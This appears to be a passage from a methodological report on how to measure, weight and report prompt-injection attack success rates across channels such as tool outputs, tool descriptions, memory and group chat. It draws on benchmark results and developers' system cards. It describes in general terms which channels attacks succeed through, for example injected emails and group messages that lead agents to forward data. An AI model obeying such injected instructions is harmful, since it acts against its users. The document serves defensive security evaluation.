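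How long the effect lasts depends on what else is in memory. In a test with optimised payloads and tasks from several domains, Letta's agent carried out the attack in about 15% of later tasks. It carried out the attack in none of them when Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into its memory. A persistence weight based on tests with an empty memory may therefore be far too high for an agent that has been in use for months.

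### A sum over exposure vectors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, combine success, damage and duration in one formula. They divide the OpenClaw agent system into "exposure vectors", such as network ports, the interface for installing plugins and the interface for running tools. For n vectors,

attack surface = sum over all vectors of P × I × G × D

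P is the measured probability that an attack on the vector succeeds. I is the share of the system's resources and credentials that a successful attacker can reach. G is the gain in privilege, measured as the ratio of privilege after the attack to privilege before it. D is how long the vector stays exploitable before someone fixes it. All four are scaled between 0 and 1, so the sum can be as high as n.

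Including P fixes the main omission in the software metric. But the sum has a clear meaning only if the attacker tries every vector and the harms are additive. In that case, the sum is the expected total harm, even if successes on different vectors are related.

The sum can rank systems in the wrong order when an attacker uses only one vector. Suppose one system has ten vectors that contribute 0.05 each, and another has a single vector that contributes 0.4. The first system has the larger sum, 0.5 against 0.4, but an attacker who picks the best vector gets 0.05 from the first and 0.4 from the second. Against this attacker, the second system is eight times as bad.

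Jamshidi and colleagues also calculate the entropy of the vectors' shares of the total, which helps to reveal this problem. Entropy is zero when one vector contributes everything, so the sum equals the largest contribution. It is highest when all n vectors contribute equally, which makes the sum n times the largest contribution. Reporting the largest contribution next to the sum would be simpler.

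The privilege factor can leave ordinary prompt injections out of the total. An agent that forwards a user's inbox to a stranger already had permission to read and send email, so the attacker gains no new privilege. If "no gain" corresponds to G = 0, this attack adds nothing to the sum even if it always works.

Another problem arises when several agents share a system that will run any action one of them proposes. The paper combines their attack surfaces with the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, which is 1 − (1 − A) × (1 − B) for two agents with surfaces A and B. The formula is valid only for probabilities, but an attack surface as the paper defines it can exceed 1. Two agents with surfaces of 3 would have a combined surface of 1 − (−2) × (−2) = −3.

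The same formula makes sense for the measured probabilities. Attacks compromised a single agent in 24% of trials and a system of seven agents in 86%, close to the 85% expected if the agents fail independently (1 − 0.76⁷). Counting a success against any agent is right here because the agents work in parallel and one unsafe proposal is enough. The formula does not apply to an attacker who has to pick one channel, because that attacker doesn't get a separate chance at each.

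### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 2026. It starts from a flaw's base score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale that runs from 0 to 10, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

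uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include autonomy, access to tools and persistent memory, and each gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

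OWASP works through an example for each of ten risks. The last row here applies the strong-mitigation factor to two of them:

| | Tool misuse | Memory manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Sum of factors | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Uplift | 0.52 | 3.06 |
| AIVSS score | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| With strong mitigation | 6.6 | 5.9 |

Much of the gap in base scores comes from a difference in access. The tool-misuse attacker needs no account and attacks over the internet, while the memory attacker is an employee with high privileges who edits the database directly. The scores therefore do not show that memory is a safer channel.

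AIVSS has no input for attack success rate. Once a working demonstration exists, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time gets the same threat multiplier as one that succeeds 90% of the time. An assessor could count a model's resistance as a mitigation, but even the strongest mitigation only multiplies the score by 0.67. The tool filter that stopped every attack in Sakib and colleagues' tests would lower a score of 9.9 only to 6.6. Some caution is reasonable, since a defence that stops every tested attack may fail against a new one. OWASP calls the 0.67 limit provisional and plans to adjust it as evidence comes in.

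Persistence has surprisingly little effect on the score. In the memory example, changing it from session-only to long-term raises the score from 8.7 to 8.9. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, long-term memory added 0.6 to 1.6 later successes per payload, which session-only memory could not have produced.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores because the scores are ordinal. They rank findings, but a one-point gap does not always mean the same difference in risk. Using the scores as channel weights raises the same problem. Scores of 9.9 and 8.9 would give weights of 53% and 47%, close to a plain average, even though the scale does not imply that the two harms are nearly equal. The AIVSS formula is open to a similar objection because it adds and multiplies CVSS scores. AIVSS is more useful for deciding which flaws to fix first than for combining attack success rates.

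### The weight at which two models change places

Sometimes an evaluator does not need exact weights, only the point at which they would change the decision. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 are a good example, because Sakib and colleagues found them weak on opposite channels. If tool outputs have weight w and tool descriptions have weight 1 − w, their attack success rates (in percent) give these scores:

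Gemini-3-Flash: 8.8w + 74.6(1 − w)

GPT-4.1: 54.9w + 6.8(1 − w)

The two models' scores are equal when 67.8(1 − w) = 46.1w, which gives w = 67.8 / 113.9 = 59.5%. Both models then score about 35.4%. GPT-4.1 scores worse than Gemini-3-Flash only if outputs get more than 59.5% of the weight. With equal weights, GPT-4.1 scores 30.9% and Gemini-3-Flash scores 41.7%.

A weight of 59.5% on outputs counts them 1.47 times as much as descriptions. Suppose reaching a tool description takes five times as much effort as reaching a tool output. If attacks through both do the same damage, outputs count five times as much, and GPT-4.1 is clearly worse (46.9% against 19.8%). If an attack through a description does three times the damage, outputs count 5/3 = 1.67 times as much, and GPT-4.1 is still slightly worse. At four times the damage, outputs count 1.25 times as much, and Gemini-3-Flash is worse. An evaluator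 who is unsure whether the damage is three or four times as great cannot rank these models with a weighted mean.

The break-even point also has a margin of error. It would move from 59.5% to 62.3% if GPT-4.1's true rate on outputs were five points lower. Break-even weights exist only when each model does better than the other on at least one channel.

### When a fix moves the attacker

Even well-founded weights can become wrong as soon as a developer acts on them. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 60% of the time on one channel and 50% on another, and 90% of recorded past attacks used the first. The weighted mean is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. If the developer then fixes the first channel completely, the weighted mean falls to 0.1 × 50% = 5%.

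An attacker who switches to the second channel after the fix still succeeds 50% of the time, down from 60% on the first channel. The weighted average falls from 59% to 5%, which overstates the improvement against that attacker. Its weights reflect the channels attackers chose while the first one worked, and after the fix they no longer have a reason to choose it.

If a share s of the first channel's attackers switches, the success rate after the fix is 5% + 45% × s. The rate is 27.5% if half of them switch, and the score of 5% is correct only if none do.

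Jamshidi and colleagues accept a defence only if it lowers the failure rate at every boundary between trusted and untrusted parts of the system, so an improvement at one boundary cannot make up for a worse result at another. Because they use the same predefined attacks before and after adding the defence, this rule can detect a defence that weakens another part of the system, but not an attacker who changes plans.

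Their defences lowered a measure of risk by 0.15 for attacks that confuse the model about its role, 0.06 for attacks that push it to use a tool, and 0.03 for attacks that imitate a policy. For hidden instructions, the risk rose by 0.01. The average over the four styles is an improvement of about 0.06, but the defences would not hinder an attacker who switched to hidden instructions. These figures are for attack styles, but the same arithmetic applies to channels.

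### Weights that follow the expected gain

One solution is to let the weights depend on the success rates. Researchers who model attacks as games often use a rule called quantal response, in which attackers usually pick the better options but sometimes make mistakes. In the form given in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021), the probability of choosing channel c is

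q(c) = exp(λ × u(c)) / [exp(λ × u(1)) + … + exp(λ × u(K))]

Here u(c) is the expected gain from channel c, and λ measures how closely the attacker follows that gain. The attacker chooses at random when λ = 0 and becomes perfectly rational as λ grows without limit (*Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets*, 2019).

If the attacker cares only about success, u(c) is the attack success rate. The expected success rate equals the equal-channel mean at λ = 0 and approaches the worst-channel rate as λ grows. It never decreases with λ, because its slope with respect to λ is the variance of the channel rates under the attacker's choices, which cannot be negative.

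Under this rule, GPT-4.1 is safer than Gemini-3-Flash at every λ, because Gemini-3-Flash has both the higher mean success rate and the larger gap between channels. At λ = 2, with rates written as fractions, the expected success rates are 60.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and 41.6% for GPT-4.1. This result assumes that both channels take the same effort and allow the same damage. If damage divided by effort were more than 74.6 / 54.9 = 1.36 times as high for outputs as for descriptions, an attacker who always picks the channel with the highest rate × damage / effort would do better against GPT-4.1 than against Gemini-3-Flash.

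The rule can also start from the attackers' existing habits. The evaluator multiplies each exponential by the share of attackers who would use that channel if all gains were equal. When a fix lowers one channel's success rate, the odds of choosing it change by a simple factor:

new odds = old odds × exp(−λ × fall in the success rate)

In the example with the 60% and 50% channels, the old odds are 9 to 1 and the fall is 0.6. The same records of past attacks lead to very different forecasts, depending on λ:

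| λ | Attackers on the second channel after the fix | Success rate after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 69% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 98% | 48.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 50.0% |

The first row uses fixed weights, so attackers keep choosing channels as they did before, even if the success rates change. If instead the 60% and 50% rates were the only reason for the 9-to-1 split, λ would be about 22. After the fix, the odds would be about 1 to 59,000, and nearly all attackers would switch channels.

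An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases from past attack counts alone, and would need to see how attackers' choices changed after success rates changed. The value of λ also depends on the units, since a λ of 10 with rates as fractions is equivalent to a λ of 0.1 with rates as percentages. An estimate of λ from one setting may not apply to another.

The expected gain can include more than the success rate. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a version that uses each attacker's valuation of the targets, which predicted choices more accurately than standard expected value. For injection channels, this valuation could include effort, damage and the risk of getting caught. In *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024), the attacker observes the defender's investments before choosing a target. Someone who tests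 an updated model before deciding where to plant a payload is in a similar position.

### How quickly real attackers move

There is good evidence that ordinary attackers do not keep looking for the best option. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studied about two million attack signatures that Symantec's security software recorded on more than a million computers. In its model, building a new exploit has a large upfront cost and reusing an old one costs almost nothing, so attackers keep using the old exploit until it is no longer profitable.

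The data mostly fit. Attackers generally used only one vulnerability per software version and preferred those that were easy to exploit. About 20% of attack pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes a similar pattern in exploit kits, the ready-made attack packages that criminals sell. Recent kits contained only three or four exploits each, and attackers kept using the same exploits for almost two years.

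This evidence supports unequal weights while attackers' preferred channel still works. An attacker who succeeds 60% of the time has little reason to test another channel, even one that might be better. But the evidence does not support keeping those weights after a fix, because in Allodi and colleagues' model the old exploit's decline makes a new one worth building.

The delay may also be shorter for prompt injection. Allodi and colleagues found one clear exception to the rule of one exploit per version, involving two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The code for one exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the other, so the second took almost no work to build. Moving a payload from a tool output to a tool description can take just as little work, and Sakib and colleagues did it without changing a byte. The attacker still needs access, which takes little effort for someone who can already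 write to both channels and a lot for someone who has to publish a tool first.

Software patches also spread slowly. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which it could take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems, so an old exploit keeps some of its value for a long time. But a company can update a hosted model for every user at once, so attackers would immediately lose the old channel and have a reason to switch.

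The study covers mass attackers, who go after many low-value targets. Targeted attackers, who study one valuable victim and tailor the attack, are a small share of attackers but are closer to the worst case. The study's statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and Allodi and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the slow turnover, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits. The 5% score might be accurate for a mass attacker for a while after the fix, but 50% is the better forecast for a targeted attacker from the first day.

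### A worst-channel rate for each attacker

Access limits an attacker's choice more firmly than habit does, so an evaluator can report a separate worst-channel rate for each type of attacker. For Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1, this gives:

| Attacker | Channels | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sender | Tool outputs | 8.8% | 54.9% |
| Web page author | Tool outputs | 8.8% | 54.9% |
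| Tool publisher | Tool outputs and descriptions | 74.6% | 54.9% |

Tool publishers have both channels because they control their tool's description and its output. The first two rows are the same only because the test had a single rate for tool outputs, measured with an attacker-controlled tool rather than real emails or web pages. Testing emails and web pages separately can give different results. On the LivePI benchmark, an email sender would succeed more often against GPT-5.3-Codex than against Gemini 3.1 Pro (20% vs. 12%), while the author of an online tutorial would succeed more often against Gemini (20% vs. 0%).

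These rows should include attacks that succeed later through memory, even though the attacker never has direct access to the memory store.

Some attackers can be ranked by access. Jamshidi and colleagues describe each attacker by several capabilities, including network reach, control over messages, influence over plugins and access to the machine. One attacker is at least as strong as another if none of its capabilities is lower. Similarly, if a tool publisher can write to every channel that an email sender can, the publisher's worst-channel rate cannot be lower than the sender's.

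They also combine the capabilities into a single weighted total, which loses this information. With equal weights, an attacker who fully controls only messages gets the same total as one who fully controls only plugins, although the two would attack through different channels. In their data, the total explained 42% of the variation in boundary failures, but its correlation with privilege gain was only 0.24 over nine observations.

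An organisation that still wants one number can weight the attackers instead of the channels. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) uses a mixture like this, giving each type of attacker a share of the population and its own way of choosing. These weights are more likely to stay valid after a fix, because closing one channel does not give an email sender the ability to publish tools. Suppose 90% of attackers can reach only the 60% channel and the rest can reach both. Fixing the first channel then does lower the overall success rate, to 5%.

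Weighting attackers instead of channels also changes the break-even point between Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1. If a share s of attackers can publish tools and the rest can only send emails, the expected success rate is 8.8% + 65.8% × s for Gemini-3-Flash and 54.9% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is therefore safer only if more than 70% of attackers can publish tools, whereas with fixed channel weights it was safer when descriptions carried more than 40.5% of the weight. The threshold is higher because a publisher who finds that descriptions rarely work on GPT-4.1 can put the payload in the tool's output instead.

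## Which claims about a model each measure supports

Someone who has measured a model on several channels usually wants to sum it up in a sentence, such as "this model is vulnerable to prompt injection" or "this model is safe enough for our office". Those two sentences need very different evidence. Most of what evaluators want to claim falls into four types:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What to report |
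|---|---|---|
| The model is vulnerable | A reliable result on one channel | The lower confidence bound for that channel |
| The model stays below a limit | Tests of every channel the attacker can reach, with a stated attempt budget | The highest of the channels' upper confidence bounds |
| Model A is safer than model B | Dominance, or the same order under all defensible weights | Both channel profiles and the break-even weights |
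| Expected harm in this deployment is X | Attack counts and costs from that deployment | Channel rates weighted by those counts and costs |

### "The model is vulnerable"

The easiest claim to support is that prompt injection can succeed against a model, because one successful attack in one channel is enough to prove it and good results in other channels cannot refute it. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise most comparisons of attack success rates, but they exempt tests that only aim to prove that a failure exists.

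The result still has to be reliable. The payload must have reached the model, the success check must be based on what the agent did, and the attack should work more than once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks from their competition, many failed against the model they had originally broken.

A claim that a model is vulnerable also needs a success rate, since enough attempts will break almost any model. On LivePI, group-chat attacks succeeded in all 15 cases against each model, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 82% on the success rate. If each of the five goals always has the same result on all three chat apps, only five cases are independent and the bound drops to 55%.

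### "The model stays below a limit"

A low average cannot support this claim if the attacker chooses the channel. For example, Zhao and colleagues gave OpenClaw a filter that screens incoming text and a gate that checks each tool call before it runs. When they repeated their attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex with these defences, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%.

With no successes in 169 independent cases, the upper bound on the case-weighted mean is 1.8%. The bounds for the separate channels are much higher:

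| | Cases | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 169 | 1.8% |
| Email, local documents or Gist | 50 each | 5.8% |
| Group chat | 15 | 18.1% |
| Repository links | 4 | 52.7% |

The same perfect score therefore supports an attack success rate below 2% for an attacker who draws a random case from the benchmark, but only below 53% for one who can choose repository links. Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the gate's rules for the resources in their own test environment, and they warn that the result is not a general safety claim.

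The limit also needs to specify how many attempts the attacker gets. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) reports that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeed 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. A limit of 20% therefore fits the single-attempt result but is far too low for an attacker who can make 200 attempts.

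### "A is safer than B"

Model A dominates model B if its attack success rate is no higher on any channel and is lower on at least one. A's worst-channel rate is then no higher than B's, and its weighted mean is no higher for any choice of weights. A buyer who accepts the test conditions can therefore prefer A without deciding which channels matter most.

Even if model A's attack success rate is no higher than model B's in any channel, A's any-channel rate may be higher, because an attacker who switches channels between scenarios may do better against A. A's any-channel rate cannot be higher if every combination of scenario and channel that succeeded against A also succeeded against B. Evaluators can check this only if they keep the result of every scenario in each channel.

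Small samples make it hard to show that A is at least as good on every channel. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 both resisted all 50 Gist attacks, but those results are compatible with a true attack success rate of 5% for Opus and 0% for Kimi. An evaluator can instead set a margin in advance and claim that A is at most, say, five percentage points worse on any channel and clearly better on at least one. A must then pass a separate test of the margin on each channel, as in Berger's method for products that must meet several standards.

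The order should also survive a change of attacks. In their competition, Dziemian and colleagues let participants choose which models to attack. Afterwards they reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could handle them, which gave a more even comparison:

| | Success per attempt in the competition | Success on the fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

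Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of all the models in both the competition and the fixed set. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the competition, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) had higher rates than Gemini on the fixed set. Both methods therefore support the claim that Opus 4.5 is safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only the competition supports the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most vulnerable.

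The fixed set has its own bias, in favour of models that participants rarely broke. It contains up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, so models that participants often broke contributed more attacks and were then tested on them again. This favours Opus, which contributed only 44. But those 44 attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The mix of attacks alone can't easily explain that asymmetry.

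When each model scores better on some channels, their ranking depends on how the channels are weighted. GPT-4.1 has a better combined score than Gemini-3-Flash across Sakib and colleagues' two channels unless tool outputs get more than 59.5% of the weight. If every weighting a buyer could defend falls on one side of that figure, the buyer can rank the two models. Otherwise, a claim that one model is better needs to state the weighting it assumes.

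### "Expected harm in this deployment is X"

For this claim, the weights have to come from the deployment. If n(c) is the expected number of attacks a year through channel c, and d(c) is the average cost of a success, then

expected harm = n(1) × p(m,1) × d(1) + … + n(K) × p(m,K) × d(K)

A benchmark can estimate p(m,c), provided that it uses the deployment's harness. It cannot supply n(c) or d(c).

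Benchmark attackers may also know more than real ones. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. They describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The rates are not a strict upper bound, though, because they include drafts that participants abandoned, and a skilled attacker who sends only a polished attack should succeed more often.

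### Whether the claim belongs to the model

All four claims are about a model, but every rate was measured on a model inside a harness. LivePI's group-chat result may reflect the harness more than the models. The group-chat attacks worked every time, even though the messages stated the attacker's goal openly and used none of the ten disguises found in the emails. They worked even when the attacker's account had never paired with OpenClaw and could not message it outside the group.

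Part of the reason is that OpenClaw gave a stranger's group message the same role, "user", as the owner's requests, while emails, files and web pages got the role "toolResult". OpenClaw separately restricted some tools to the owner, but this did not change how the message looked to the model.

The label is probably only part of the explanation, and Zhao and colleagues call it only one of the main causes. A group message also addresses the agent by name and is the only request the agent has at that moment, whereas an injected email competes with the user's task.

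An evaluator could isolate the effect of the role label by sending the same messages to the same model and changing only the role to "toolResult". In the LivePI paper's notation, this keeps the model Π and replaces Γ, the function that builds its input. If the success rate fell to between 2% and 20%, the range for emails, the label would explain most of the result. If it stayed near 100%, the cause would more likely be the direct address or the lack of a competing task.

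Separating models from harnesses more generally takes at least two of each, with the same attacks in all four combinations. Writing p(Π,Γ) for the attack success rate of model Π in harness Γ,

effect of changing the harness = p(Π₁,Γ₁) − p(Π₁,Γ₂)

effect of changing the model = p(Π₁,Γ₁) − p(Π₂,Γ₁)

If model 1 has the lower attack success rate in both harnesses, the evaluator has some basis for calling the model itself safer. If the order reverses between harnesses, the evaluator has to name the harness in the claim. Equal rates of 100% don't show that two models are equally easy to fool, because a harness that makes every attack succeed hides any difference between them.

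Anthropic has published a comparison of this kind for browser agents. In a post on prompt-injection defences, Anthropic gives success rates for four models alone and with two sets of safeguards, against an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment:

| | Model alone | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
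| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Switching from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5 lowers the rate by 4.0 points. Adding the new safeguards to Haiku lowers it by 9.6 points, so a developer using Haiku would gain more from adding the safeguards than from switching to Opus.

The order of the models also depends on the safeguards. Haiku does better than both Sonnet models without safeguards and slightly worse with either set. Chance could explain those small gaps, but Opus has the lowest rate in every column. "Opus 4.5 resists these browser attacks better than the other three" is therefore a claim about the model that holds in three versions of the system. (The rates count only attacks that the model encountered, so they leave out differences in exposure.)

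### When two success rates are comparable

Two attack success rates from the same harness may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and they set two conditions for comparing such estimates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately estimates its own probability. They ask evaluators to define the success criterion, the distribution of attacker goals, and the attack conditions before measuring anything.

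The main example of an incoherent comparison comes from jailbreak research. A published comparison gave success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the older method sampled one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison does not show that the new method is better.

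Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. Another study had tried 160 unmodified requests once each on Llama 2 7B and reported success for 31%. Chouldechova's team sampled 50 responses to each request at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the other study scored 88% with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over the unmodified requests could have come from the extra tries.

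A rate can also be inaccurate because the judge makes mistakes. If the true rate is α, and the judge recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures as successes, then

expected measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. It might miss more real successes on one and raise more false alarms on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model, and the same advice applies to channels.

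False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. A judge with T = 90% and F = 3% would report about 4.7% for a model whose true rate is 2%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − F) / (T − F)

LivePI used GPT-5.3 as its judge, and one of the five models it tested was GPT-5.3-Codex. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results. They reduced the risk by also checking for concrete effects, such as sent emails and changed firewall settings.

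The success criterion can change a comparison even if the judge makes no mistakes. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Claude Opus 4.5 met both conditions in 0.5% of attempts but carried out the harmful action in roughly 2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 8.5% and about 16%. Gemini's rate is 17 times as high as Opus's by the stricter criterion and about eight times as high when only the action is counted.

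Very few published comparisons fully meet the two conditions, but some gaps are too large for the mismatch to explain. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants spread their effort unevenly and that the absolute rates therefore do not measure security in deployment. They defend the order of the models because most models faced 130 to 160 participants, models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates, and the order stayed largely stable during the competition. These reasons are convincing for the gap between 0.5% and 8.5%, but much weaker for the order of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%).

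Unequal attempt budgets are harder to excuse than judge errors, because repetition alone can raise the attack success rate from 31% to 83%. An evaluator can estimate the effect of judge errors by rescoring a sample of runs by hand, but correcting for unequal numbers of attempts requires the result of each attempt, which many published studies do not provide.

### How developers report their own results

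Anthropic divides its results mainly by what the agent is doing. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate results for external red teaming, a live bug bounty, coding, computer use and browser use. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also has separate results for coding, computer use and browser use.

These categories are agent settings, and each can include several injection channels. A coding agent reads configuration files, pull requests, web pages and tool descriptions. If the attacker never wrote to a tool description, a 0% success rate for coding doesn't measure the agent's resistance to injections there. In the earlier test of a coding agent on GitHub, the same attacks always worked in a configuration file and never in a pull request, so a single rate for "coding" can leave out large differences between channels.

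Separate results for each setting are still more informative than a single total. According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.6 card also separates results by attempt count and by whether safeguards are on. Attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts without safeguards. In the graphical interface, the success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so an average across the two settings would misstate the rate in both.

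News coverage tends to generalize from one setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the Opus 5 card's attack success rate of 0% over 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound is 2.3%, which is strong evidence that these attacks rarely work, but not that stronger attacks would fail. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

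The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes a more careful comparative claim, that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. This is close to dominance, but "about as well" needs a defined margin, and the evaluations cover settings instead of channels. Anthropic tested coding and computer-use agents without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so those results better reflect the model itself.

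Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes a shorter and stronger claim than the card, calling the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The card's summary uses the words "about as well" in its comparison, then warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A buyer who read only the post would miss both the weaker wording and the warning.

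OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026), an article about an automated attacker, reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Once several models score near 0%, a test can no longer rank them, and the low rates may only show that the attacks are old. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find new attacks. A stronger attacker makes a claim that a model stays below a limit more credible, but results from before and after the change of attacker are not comparable unless the developer also retests the older models with the new attacker.

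Outsiders can rarely repeat such tests. Zhao and colleagues note that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark built from a competition with 1.8 million submissions. The benchmark's owners keep most of the attacks private so that developers cannot train against them. As a result, readers have to trust the developer and the owners about which channels the benchmark covers.

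### A leaderboard run by a security vendor

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks 22 models by a single attack success rate. The company, which sells AI security services, took professional tasks from the benchmark GDPval and added attacks modelled on ones its threat researchers had found. The agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio while the attacker tries to steal data or install ransomware.

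| | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

A vendor has a commercial reason to find high success rates, and PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark has the leading rates against models from every provider. Developers have the opposite incentive. The vendor's incentive does little to weaken evidence that a model is vulnerable, because a verified success counts no matter who found it. It casts more doubt on the size of the rate, which depends on the cases the vendor chose to include.

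The intervals may also be too narrow. All 22 rates match multiples of 1/210, and the intervals are about as wide as 200 independent runs would give. The note under the chart gives "k=5", which may mean five runs on each of 42 cases. Runs of the same case tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 210 runs give about as much information as 70 independent ones, and the interval for Claude Fable 5.2 widens from about ±4 to ±7 points. With either interval width, the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is well within the noise, but the gap between either model and Grok 4.5 is not.

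If "k=5" instead means that an attack counts as successful when any of five tries succeeds, the rates describe a more persistent attacker and are not comparable with single-attempt rates from elsewhere.

Claude Opus 5 has rates of 0% in Anthropic's browser test, 2.0% in Gray Swan's test and 10.0% on FrontierBreach. These rates don't contradict each other, because the tasks, attacks and attempt budgets differ. Comparisons within each test are more useful. Opus 5 has a much lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierBreach. It also did better in Gong and colleagues' tests of incorrect answers and actions, through both documents and tool outputs, with either one or three attempts. Results from two independent teams support the claim that Opus 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol against attacks like these. A single leaderboard rate could not show whether this order holds on each channel.

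### A worked reporting form

A report that supports all four claims can fit on one page. In this invented example, an evaluator compares two models for an office assistant, using the same 300 scenarios on each of three channels. Each scenario has its own attack technique, so the evaluator treats the scenarios as independent. The form begins with the test conditions:

- Harness: the office assistant, version 4.2, with its normal safeguards on.
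- Access assumption: outsiders can send emails, colleagues can also edit shared documents, and tool publishers can write tool descriptions and send emails.
- Attempt budget: three tries per scenario and channel, with the same attack-writing model revising the payload after each failure.
- Success criterion: a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.
- Untested: memory, web pages, messages from other agents, and payloads in several channels at once.

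The results come next, with 95% intervals for each channel:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 2.0% (0.7–4.3%) | 6.0% (3.6–9.3%) |
| Shared documents | 8.0% (5.2–11.7%) | 16.0% (12.0–20.6%) |
| Tool descriptions | 20.0% (15.6–25.0%) | 12.0% (8.5–16.2%) |
| Worst-channel rate | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Any-channel rate | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Weighted score (equal weights) | 10.0% | 11.3% |

Model A has the better weighted score but the worse worst-channel rate. If tool descriptions get weight t and emails and documents split the rest equally, the weighted scores, in percent, are 5 + 15t for A and 11 + t for B. The two models break even at t = 43%.

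The break-even weight for tool descriptions depends on how the remaining weight is divided between emails and documents. It is 33% if all the remaining weight goes to emails and 50% if it all goes to documents. Model A therefore has the better score whenever tool descriptions get less than a third of the weight, and Model B does whenever they get more than half. Between those values, the order depends on the other two weights.

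The evaluator can now write one sentence for each claim:

- Vulnerability: "In this assistant, attacks through tool descriptions succeed against Model A in at least 15% of scenarios like those tested, within three tries."
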